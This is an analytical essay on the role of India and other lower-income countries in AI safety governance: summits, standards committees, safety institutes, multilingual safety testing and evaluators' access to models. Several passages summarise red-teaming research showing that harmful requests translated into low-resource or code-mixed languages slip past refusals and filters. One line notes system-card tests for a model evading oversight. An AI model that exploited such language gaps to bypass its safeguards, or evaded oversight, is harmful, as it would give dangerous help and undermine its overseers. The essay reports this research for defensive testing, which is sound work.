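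The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which the chairs found agreement, including the need for sustained investment to close gaps in computing, skills and institutions, and the protection of human rights, especially those of children. Developing countries can fairly claim that the chairs' summary reflects their priorities, but it commits nobody to a sum of money and sets no test that a model must pass. The next session is in New York in May 2027, and a funded programme by then would be a much better sign of these countries' influence than a second summary.

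### Who wrote the International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a separate review of the evidence on advanced AI, after the first summit in 2023. Bengio chairs it, and Britain's institute provides the secretariat. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report credited 96 experts. Thirty countries each nominated one person to an advisory panel, and about a third of those countries were lower-income, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. The nominees commented on drafts, but the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, and a separate group of writers decided what went in. This is a sensible way to keep governments from softening scientific findings, but it also limits each country's official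 nominee to reviewing.

The writing group included the emigrants Heidari and Sayash Kapoor. Kapoor studied at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur before moving to Princeton. Someone with a first degree from India can therefore help draft a major safety document, but this route goes through an American university.

Ravindran was India's nominee, chaired the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines, and now sits on the UN panel. He is well qualified for all three roles, but India's shortage of leading researchers limits its diplomacy as well as its labs. A country with more senior researchers at home could fill these roles with different people and keep several of them in each discussion.

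### Votes and drafts in technical standards

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, have a joint committee on AI called SC 42. It produced ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, including how it assesses risks and who is responsible for them. Companies can pay an auditor to certify that they meet it. The standard is voluntary, but a government or a large customer can make it a condition of a contract.

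Each participating country has one vote, so India's counts as much as America's. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. About 40 countries participate. If they all voted, 11 could block a draft, so a group of lower-income countries could stop a standard they opposed.

In a committee of this size, a new project needs enough votes and at least five participating countries to provide experts. An editor then prepares successive drafts over two or three years, while experts from national bodies argue over the wording. Their employers usually pay for their time. Microsoft or Huawei can afford to send an engineer to every meeting, but a university in Nairobi or a start-up in Pune will struggle to. A shortage of engineers therefore directly reduces a country's influence over standards, and paying for the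 time and travel of twenty good people would be one of the cheapest ways to increase it.

A country can have good engineers and still have no vote on some important standards. India, for example, has no vote on the European committee that writes the standards companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits have no permanent organisation. The host sets the agenda and prepares a declaration, other governments comment, and leaders decide whether to endorse it.

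| Summit | Main concern | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU; start of the Safety Report |
| Seoul, 2024 | Limits that companies set for themselves | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks |
| Paris, 2025 | Public benefit, sustainability and access | Declaration with 61 signatories, without Britain or the United States |
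| New Delhi, 2026 | Use, skills and development | Declaration with 88 signatories at first; company commitments on use and languages |

The Seoul commitments were the most demanding for companies. Each company agreed to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if the company could not keep the risks below that level. None of the original 16 companies was Indian.

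In the Carnegie Endowment collection *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh describes how, by the New Delhi summit, the agenda had moved towards the spread of AI and its effects on development. The change began in Paris, so India was not responsible for all of it. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives India's theme as "People, Planet and Progress".

#### The declaration

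The New Delhi summit ran from 16 to 20 February. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that more than 100 countries took part, but one participant found that hardly anyone had come from China because the dates overlapped with the Chinese New Year. China still endorsed the summit's declaration, as did the United States. The first count of endorsers was 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian government information site Vikaspedia, later gave a total of 91.

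The declaration's seven themes, called chakras, cover access to AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social inclusion, skills, and efficient systems. Safety is only one of these themes, whereas it was the reason for the Bletchley summit. All the principles are voluntary, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*.

India clearly shaped the text. The Council of the EU sent European delegations a late draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), that still had a blank for the number of countries. The draft already opened with the Sanskrit principle of welfare and happiness for all, and the version adopted by the AI Impact Summit (2026) keeps that opening almost unchanged. European governments could comment on India's document and ask for changes. This reverses the pattern Okolo and Raji criticise, in which poorer countries sign agreements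 that others have drafted.

India may have won broad support by settling for weak commitments. A text that Washington and Beijing can both sign within a week is unlikely to require much of either. The summit also announced several projects, including a network of scientific institutions that use AI and a guide to training workers, according to The Asia Group's *India's AI trajectory from consensus to capability*. These could help lower-income countries if someone funds them, but they don't set rules for testing or controlling models.

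#### The companies' commitments

On 19 February leading AI companies announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group names Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, alongside four Indian developers supported by the IndiaAI Mission: Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The national computing programme has therefore helped India's diplomacy, since India needed its own developers to have any signatories.

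The first commitment is to study how people use AI and share the results in anonymous, aggregated form, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. Governments could use the results to make policy on jobs and skills. The second is to test models better in more languages and local settings. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called the initiative part of a "Global South-led perspective on AI governance", PTI reported.

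The language commitment comes closest to a norm that India has shaped. It concerns how companies evaluate their models, it addresses a need that Indian institutions had raised, and foreign laboratories accepted it. However, it sets no minimum number of languages and no minimum score, so a company could meet it by testing in Hindi alone. India will have changed how laboratories work if they start to publish safety results in Telugu, Bengali and Hausa and to delay releases when the results are poor.

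#### After the summit

Most of the summit's immediate results were about investment and trade. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports a $200 billion boost to investment and India's entry into Pax Silica, an American-led group on supply chains for chips and AI. India moved closer to the United States on hardware at the same summit where it spoke for the Global South on governance. These positions are compatible, but a country that depends on American chips has a reason to be careful about proposing rules that American companies oppose.

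Indian groups outside government also used the summit to prepare for Geneva. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes comments that civil society groups, companies and academics developed during and after the summit, partly through a centre at National Law University Delhi. Switzerland will host the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, so India no longer controls the agenda.

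### India's safety institute and guidelines

Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. In May 2025 the ministry invited institutions to apply as partners, and in July 2026 the government was still setting the institute up. The government plans a small central office to coordinate research at universities and other partners, so most of the researchers will stay on their own institutions' payrolls.

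The institute falls under Safe and Trusted AI, a part of the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of ₹20.46 crore (about $2.4 million) over five years. That is 0.2% of the mission's budget, or about $480,000 a year, enough to pay two leading researchers $200,000 each with little left for anything else. Britain gave the forerunner of its own institute £100 million in 2023, roughly fifty times India's five-year budget. Indian salaries are lower, but not by enough to make up the difference.

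The ministry has used the money to fund 13 projects, chosen in two rounds. They include work at the Indian Institute of Technology Jodhpur on machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular information from a trained model. Teams at several institutes are developing ways to detect fake video and voices. Digital Futures Lab, a research group, is working with the data organisation Karya to study gender bias in language models' farming advice. This work is useful and addresses harms that Indians already face, but a team that can detect a cloned voice does not necessarily know how to check whether a frontier model could help someone attack a power grid. Such checks require specialist knowledge, security clearances and early access to the model.

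The ministry published India's AI governance guidelines in November 2025. Ravindran's committee took the guidelines' seven principles from an earlier report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India. One of them, "innovation over restraint", is that responsible innovation should take priority over caution, all else being equal. The guidelines recommend relying for now on existing laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, and filling specific gaps later. They propose a group of ministries and regulators to coordinate policy, a committee of experts to advise it, and a national database of AI incidents. The safety institute would do the technical work.

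The committee's guidelines mention loss of control over AI among the risks. Foreign developers could also learn from an incident database about failures they would never see in California. But the guidelines do not require developers to test a frontier model before releasing it in India.

### A different safety norm or a lower priority?

Vaishnaw and his officials present access and use as part of safety. The best argument for their view concerns language. In 2023 researchers at Brown University found that GPT-4 was far more likely to help with harmful requests translated into languages such as Zulu than with the same requests in English. A model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon in English but agrees in another language is unsafe for everyone, because English speakers can use a translation tool. Testing in more languages therefore helps prevent both catastrophic misuse and everyday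 mistakes, and India is right to press for it.

Access can also support safety indirectly. A health ministry without its own engineers has to rely on a supplier's claims about a diagnostic tool. Some of the capacity governments asked for in Geneva would let them check those claims themselves.

These arguments cover only part of India's agenda. Cheap GPUs, job training and AI for farmers may be excellent policies, but they do not make a frontier model easier to control. India appears to give catastrophic risk a lower priority. The institute was unfinished eighteen months after its announcement, its share of the mission's budget is tiny, and the New Delhi commitments contain no equivalent of the limits that companies accepted in Seoul.

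India's choice is understandable, because it has no company at the frontier to restrain, and fraud and fake videos already harm its citizens. But an AI-assisted cyberattack on an Indian bank would do the same damage wherever the model came from. Taking the risk more seriously would also cost little. One per cent of the mission's budget would be about ₹104 crore ($12 million), five times what Safe and Trusted AI receives now.

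### Do seats, votes and markets give real weight?

Okolo and Raji want the countries of the Global Majority to help originate agreements. These countries appear to have a smaller role in writing them than the number of seats they hold in some places would suggest.

| Body | Lower-income seats | Who writes | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of safety institutes | 1 of 10 | Mostly institutes in rich countries | Guidance for evaluators |
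| UN scientific panel | About 17 of 40 | Panel members, with outside contributors | Annual review of evidence |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | About a third of 30 national nominees | Chair and a separate writing group | Review of evidence |
| ISO/IEC committee on AI | One vote per participating country | Experts from national bodies | Voluntary standards |
| Main AI summits | 1 of 4 hosts | Host government | Voluntary declarations |

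Lower-income countries hold the most seats in the bodies whose work is furthest from the detailed testing of models. Expertise partly explains this, since testing guidance written by people who had never tested a model wouldn't make anyone safer. But it also reflects whom the founders invited, and India has people who could contribute to the network now.

Countries that help draft AI rules do not always accept them. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. Okolo and Raji found that, as of July 2025, none of the five was among its 16 signatories. Legal review and elections can delay a signature, so the missing signatures may be weak evidence of whether these countries' negotiators got what they wanted.

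Governments also borrow heavily from rules written elsewhere. AI bills in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico all sort systems by level of risk, as the EU's act does. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations adapted this approach in its 2024 guide, but left out the category of uses too dangerous to allow. Governments can still adapt the structure they copy to local choices, though most of the original thinking happened in Brussels.

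Large countries can still regulate AI without an international committee's permission. India has one of the world's largest groups of AI users, so companies have a strong incentive to obey its rules. In February 2026, India began to require labels on AI-generated images, audio and video, and gave platforms three hours to remove unlawful content after an official order. Indian officials wrote these rules and foreign companies must follow them, which is more than any summit declaration has achieved. China and the EU also have labelling rules.

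India's earlier attempt to control the release of models shows the limits of this power. In March 2024 the IT ministry told platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to Indians. Entrepreneurs and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. The episode suggests that India can more easily regulate what AI companies show its citizens than which models they release. Better technical staff would help, because a regulator who can specify which test a model must pass is much harder to dismiss than one who only tells companies to get permission.

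Smaller countries need allies, because a laboratory would lose little by leaving Uganda or Bolivia. The African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations could negotiate on behalf of a market of hundreds of millions of people. Forty-nine African countries endorsed a joint declaration on AI in Kigali in April 2025, which shows that they can agree on general aims. They have not yet agreed on a condition that a company must meet before it sells a model in Africa.

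### Who will draft the Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the leaders' summit in Miami in December 2026, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
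- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The G20 is a promising place to negotiate because its members include Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa as well as the countries with the leading laboratories. It works by consensus, so any member could in principle block an agreement.

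Britain has done the drafting so far, and AISI will publish details of the proposed international standards before the Miami meeting. Burnham's announcement mentions conversations with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and a planned one with the head of OpenAI, but none with the government of a lower-income country. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on a Politico analysis, describes the aim as uniting rich countries around common standards. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, which is different from sharing the draft with them, though officials may well have consulted others in private.

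Most attention has gone to the two largest powers, the United States and China. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both on board. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham presents Britain as an honest broker. Washington and Beijing have begun their own talks on AI. If Burnham secures a compromise between them, he may be reluctant to reopen it at Brazil's request.

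American resistance is the most obvious obstacle. In September a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). The same week, G20 ministers agreed on the Carolina Principles, which call for investment in research and the adoption of new technology (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*, 2026). The principles also favour existing rules for each industry over new regulation (IANS, *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles*, 2026). India's own guidelines take a similar approach. India may therefore side with the United States against Britain on this question, so more influence for lower-income countries would not necessarily produce stricter rules.

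Burnham has a precedent in Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 during the financial crisis. In 2009 the bodies that write international banking rules admitted Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and other large developing economies as full members. Britain could similarly propose inviting India and Brazil to join the network of AI safety institutes and help write its next guidance, on AI agents.

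Readers will be able to check who shaped the compact by comparing its published drafts. India might ask for safety tests in the main languages of every country where a company sells its model, and Indonesia might ask that developers report incidents to the governments of affected countries as well as to their own. If either demand is missing from AISI's first text but appears in the final one, a lower-income country will have helped write the rule.

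## Whether a wider spread of engineers changes safety practice

Engineers in lower-income countries have influenced AI safety mainly by testing models for failures that the leading laboratories had overlooked. Kenyan researchers wrote fraud and phishing tasks for an international test of AI agents in 2025, and an Indian developer now reports its results on a safety test for Indian languages. There is much less evidence that emigrants change policy inside the laboratories, or that developers in lower-income countries set standards for others. Evaluators need access to models, and a company or the US government can suddenly withdraw it.

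### People inside the leading laboratories

An engineer who grew up in India may notice a failure that colleagues from California would miss. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) is a good example. All four authors grew up in India and were working at American universities or Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of people from 16 countries doing everyday things, such as cooking or playing golf, and measured how closely each picture resembled a plain picture of a person from the same country.

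On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the average was 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia, and 0.74 for the 13 other countries. In the images, British golfers wore golf clothes, while Egyptians wore a pharaoh's headcloth even on a flight. An earlier study of Indian images had named this pattern exoticism because existing lists of AI harms did not describe it well.

These researchers worked outside the leading laboratories, so they could choose what to study and publish what they found. Laboratory staff have more power to fix a model but less freedom to choose what they study. Their managers decide which risks to measure and what results a model needs before release, and staff follow the same policy wherever they come from.

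Engineers' employers and training probably affect safety practice more than their countries of origin do. Indian graduates make up about a fifth of the American AI workforce, yet Hindi was the only Indian language in which Anthropic reported harmful-request tests for its September 2026 model. This comparison is rough because there is no reliable count of Indian graduates at Anthropic. A laboratory could test the effect of origin directly by asking staff from different countries to separately list a new model's likely harms, then counting the harms that only one group listed.

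Citizenship can also limit what emigrants do. A US government order restricting two Anthropic models in June 2026 covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, according to IANS's *Anthropic pauses foreign access to advanced AI models over US directive* (2026). Under the order, an engineer from Chennai on an H-1B visa could not use a model they had helped build.

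### Safety work by domestic developers

Sarvam AI trained its models on both standard and India-specific risks. It used automated attacks to find prompts that made the models misbehave, paired each prompt with a safe answer, and trained the models on the pairs. Its internal specification was "inspired by public frontier model constitutions", the documents in which leading foreign laboratories describe how their models should behave. These laboratories have therefore influenced Sarvam's general principles, but there is no sign yet that Sarvam has influenced them.

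*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports safety results for another Indian model, Evon v3.3. The model was 86.5% accurate on 5,965 examples in 12 Indian languages. It did best on harmless and ambiguous-but-safe prompts, so its accuracy on the harmful ones must have been lower. The paper also includes a mixed result on a test of stereotypes, of a kind few companies volunteer. The model had become more willing to commit to an answer, which helped when the question contained enough information but produced more stereotyped answers when it did not.

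Leading laboratories test for a wider range of dangers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and signs that the model might evade oversight. Outside testers also attacked the safeguards. One of them, Trajectory Labs, sent over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours of testing.

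A developer a year behind the leaders can reasonably do less safety work, because anyone who wants to misuse a model can download a stronger one. This justification will weaken as Indian models improve.

Outsiders are not filling the gap either. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reviews the 12 developers first chosen by the IndiaAI Mission but leaves out safety. For some of them, it reports finding no standard results even on ability. The government could easily change this by requiring developers to publish safety results as a condition of its computing subsidy.

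Africa and Latin America offer less to compare. The South African company Lelapa AI trained and tested its InkubaLM model on eight graphics processors, using free Microsoft credits. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of 12 African evaluation projects, classes that work as a test of ability, not safety. Latam-GPT started from a Meta model. American researchers showed in 2023 that further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless, so a team that adapts a foreign model can't rely on the original developer's safety tests.

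### Who does safety research

In research on AI bias, which is one part of safety, *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 1,145 authors in the United States and 64 in India, a ratio of about 18 to 1. Among first authors, the ratio was 304 to 20, or about 15 to 1. Both ratios are much larger than the American lead among all AI authors and inventors, which is about fourfold. The gap could be even wider in research on dangerous capabilities, which needs more computing power and better access to models.

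The study also found a weak to moderate association between country and research subject. Having more Indian researchers would probably change which problems the field works on, but the change might be small if their funding still came from the same places.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) examined six years of conference papers, during which AI safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities. A paper on jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) may protect these communities without naming them, but researchers who never mention a group are unlikely to have looked for harms particular to it.

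A few organisations in lower-income countries specialise in safety. The Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, headed by Balaraman Ravindran, works on fairness, explainable models and policy, and received early support from Google. In Nairobi, the ILINA Program trains African researchers to work on severe risks from AI, mainly through governance. AI Safety South Africa runs courses in Cape Town, and the Condor camps have introduced talented Brazilian students to the field.

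### Testing in local languages

Safety testing in local languages has produced the strongest evidence that wider participation finds real problems. Estimates of how large the problems are differ, partly because the studies measure different things.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety institutes' joint test in ten languages. The institutes started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. They translated all or some of these into the other nine languages and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Human reviewers decided whether each answer was acceptable.

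On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Every language came within roughly 10% to 15% of the English result. Jailbreaks were much more effective. In Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. In Kiswahili, the two models also differed by up to 31 percentage points on a single subject, so a Kenyan's protection depended heavily on which model they used.

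Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, found that models often responded differently to the same prompt in different languages. Both researchers work for the American company Oracle. Their team wrote 500 prompts about caste, religion, politics, health and other subjects, and native speakers translated them into 12 South Asian languages. Ten models gave 60,000 answers, and another model, GPT-4o, labelled each one safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. It labelled nearly 19% unsafe. All the translations of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time.

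The 12.8% figure sounds worse than it is, because one differing label among the 12 languages counts as disagreement. If each answer had an independent 84% chance of receiving the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match for only about one prompt in eight. GPT-4o's mistakes would also lower the figure. If it mislabelled one answer in ten at random, a model that treated every language identically would get 12 matching labels for only about 28% of prompts. Human reviewers checked 3,000 answers and agreed with GPT-4o fairly well, but far from perfectly.

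Individual cases are still troubling. For a prompt about whether Brahmins are superior to other castes, GPT-4o labelled the result unsafe in English and Hindi, but safe or ambiguous in Odia, Telugu and Punjabi. Engineers writing a test in California might never have included the question.

#### Why refusals fail to carry over

Training data for models contains very little text in many of these languages. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found that African languages make up less than 0.5% of FineWeb2, a large multilingual collection of web pages. They considered only 58 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages for the three higher levels of readiness for safety tests, and the rest need basic data first.

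*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) looked for a cause inside the models. A model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, and a harmful English request shifts those numbers in a direction associated with refusal. Harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili produced less than 10% of that shift in most combinations of language and model. The models seemed to represent the prompt's topic without connecting it to what they had learned about refusing.

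A weak refusal signal does not always lead to a dangerous answer, because a model that writes nonsense in Twi, for example, cannot give useful instructions in it. This accidental protection disappears as the model's Twi improves, so a laboratory that teaches a model a new language without extending its safety training to that language could make the model more dangerous.

#### Problems with the tests

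The multilingual safety test in *Inspect India Evals* (2026) was too easy to help a government choose between the five open-weight models, which all scored 100%. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out that most multilingual tests only check whether the model refuses, and that bad grammar can distort the result. It instead has the model choose between fixed answers and measures the probability the model assigns to each.

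Everyday language is also messier than most test prompts. Many Indians mix Hindi and English in one sentence, and *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) argues that safety filters designed in English often fail on such text. People who speak this way are the obvious choice to write the tests.

Researchers have begun to build filters as well as tests. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a filter for Indian languages that correctly classified 87% of requests in English and 84% of those in Hindi and Kannada. It also correctly classified 87% of models' answers in English, but only 79% in Kannada. Developers can add such a filter to an existing model without retraining the model, but a filter with 79% accuracy would make too many mistakes to be the only safeguard.

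#### Whether laboratories have changed their tests

In New Delhi in February 2026, Anthropic and other companies promised to test their models in more languages. Anthropic's September system card reports tests of how the model handles harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The card also covers tests of knowledge in 42 languages, including Yoruba and Igbo, and a separate test in ten Indian languages. Anthropic therefore knows how well the model answers questions in Yoruba or Tamil, but the card does not report how it handles harmful requests in those languages.

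Commercial interest alone cannot explain the choice of languages, since Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia or China. The list may have been the same before New Delhi, so it is poor evidence that the promise had any effect.

The card combines all seven languages into one score. Without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, the model avoided helping with 94.67% of harmful requests. If each language had the same number of prompts, the Hindi score could be as low as 63% if the other six were 100%. That is very unlikely, but Anthropic could rule it out by publishing a score for each language.

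Evon's developers have gone further with Indian languages. They adopted the IndicSafe test within about seven months of its publication, and their 86.5% score comes from it. This is a traceable change in how a developer tests its model, although the developer is small and the two people who wrote the test work for an American company.

### Who gets access to the models

Adan and colleagues distinguish control over the design of an evaluation from control over the computing, data, money and model access it needs. They rated how independent African participants were in each project.

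| Project | Who designed the test | Who controlled the resources | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya in the ten-language test | Foreign institutes | Foreign institutes | None |
| Kenya in the agent test | Shared | Foreign institutes | Minimal |
| Uhura, by Masakhane | African researchers | Foreign companies | Partial |
| Speech test by Sunbird AI, Uganda | African researchers | African researchers | High |
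| SAfriSenti, South Africa | African researchers | African researchers | High |

Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so they accept that the link between resources and independence is partly a matter of definition. Their more useful finding is that control over design alone never gave African researchers more than partial independence.

Kenya's work on the agent test is the clearest case of a lower-income country shaping international safety practice. Kenya's institute was one of only two outside the lead institutes to contribute new tasks. Its fraud, phishing and impersonation tasks brought regional risks into a test that rich countries had organised. But a lead institute ran the tasks and scored them with its own tools. There is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the network's three published exercises. Canada has no such record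 either, so national income does not fully explain this.

The automated scoring in the agent test was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India was not a member, so no Indian institute was there to catch the errors. Scoring can also be poor in richer countries' languages. In the earlier ten-language test, people disagreed with the automated judge most often in Japanese (18.9% of cases), followed by Telugu (15.0%).

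Sunbird's study used about 20 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $40 at $2 an hour. It could be independent at such a low cost because it tested speech recognition, which does not require a leading laboratory's model. Uhura, however, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic and relied partly on free credits from OpenAI. None of the 12 projects documented access to a commercial model's internals or to a version before release, so any findings about a commercial model came after its developer had decided to sell it.

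#### The June 2026 shutdown

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Deccan Chronicle's *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026) reports that the government gave no specific details of its security concern. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began to restore access the next day.

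For almost three weeks, customers in both Bengaluru and Boston could not use the models. But the order itself distinguished between people by nationality, and a company that could check every user's citizenship might have cut off only the foreigners.

The harm to users and evaluators in India is hard to measure. A start-up could switch to an older model and accept somewhat worse results, but a research group halfway through a study of Fable 5 had no substitute. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* that Anthropic added a new classifier, a filter that blocks attempts to exploit the model, before restoring access. Safety tests from before and after the shutdown may therefore not be comparable.

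A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to new models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). India's guidelines include no comparable provision. Anthropic also gives direct access to Mythos 5.1, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5.1, only to people and organisations it has vetted. An institute in Chennai or Nairobi would have to pass that vetting to study what the model can do without the extra safeguards.

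Open-weight models solve part of this problem, because nobody can switch off a copy a researcher has already downloaded. The study of refusal signals also needed access to the models' internals, which open weights provide. But the best open models are some months behind the leading closed ones, so researchers who use only open models will usually find new dangers late.

Adan and colleagues propose that every participant in a joint test get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. If the network adopted this proposal, Kenya could rerun its own fraud tasks whenever a new model came out. That would take little extra work, since the tasks already exist.

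### What gives China influence

China has strong researchers, leading AI companies, a lot of computing power and a state that uses its authority over all three. Because it has all four, its history cannot show which matters most, but places with only some of them offer clues.

Canada influences AI safety through researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. The European Union has few leading developers, but foreign laboratories follow its rules because it has a rich market and binding law. Taiwan has little say in AI safety even though it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but its diplomatic isolation makes it an unusual case.

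Research output alone does not seem to give a country much control over safety rules. China holds 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%, according to figures Okolo and Raji cite, yet China has no comparable lead in writing safety rules that other countries follow. Most authors at the leading AI conference also earned their first degree in China. Their work matters politically mainly because Chinese companies can turn it into models that people use.

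These companies also spread Chinese design choices abroad, without any government having to negotiate it. A developer supported by the IndiaAI Mission made its model Varya by distilling Alibaba's open Wan 2.2, which means training Varya to imitate it. An Indian team that does this inherits some of Alibaba's decisions about data and behaviour, and has to find and correct the ones that do not suit India.

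Within China, the state influences safety practice. Since August 2023, many chatbots have had to pass a security assessment and be registered with the authorities before companies can offer them to the public. India soon abandoned its attempt to control releases. A strict rule could have left Indians without the best models, whereas China had domestic companies ready to serve its users.

Despite its shortage of chips, China is in talks on AI with the United States, which restricts the chips that China can buy. The United States has a strong reason to negotiate because a Chinese company could release a dangerous model regardless of what American laboratories do. This gives other governments an uncomfortable incentive, since being able to create a risk may bring them more influence than being able to detect one.

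### More developers or more evaluators

If more countries follow that incentive, common standards could become harder to keep, and strict standards at some developers would not prevent a mistake by another. Suppose each frontier developer had an independent 2% chance a year of releasing a seriously dangerous model. The chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 10% with five developers and about 33% with twenty.

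This worry applies only to developers close to the frontier, and no developer in India, Africa or Latin America is currently that close. Established developers' models can also have weak safeguards. In IndicSafe, the highest rates of unsafe answers came from small, older models by Alibaba (49.5%) and Mistral (45.5%). People can already download those models, so a new Indian model adds little danger. The concern would become serious if several more countries trained models as capable as the leading ones without the money or staff to test them properly.

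By the same arithmetic, more evaluators will find more faults. If one team finds 30% of a model's serious faults, five teams that search independently will find about 83%. Five teams that translate the same English prompts will find far fewer, because they will tend to miss the same faults. Evaluators from more countries therefore help most when they write their own questions, as Kenya did for its fraud tasks, rather than translate them from English, as Uhura did.

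Governments can add evaluators without adding frontier developers. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but many useful tests need only a few native speakers, some computing power and reliable access to the model. A country that wants influence over AI safety can start with these tests and see results within a year. Local tests also don't have to weaken common standards, because a laboratory can add a Kiswahili fraud test while keeping all its existing checks for biological weapons.
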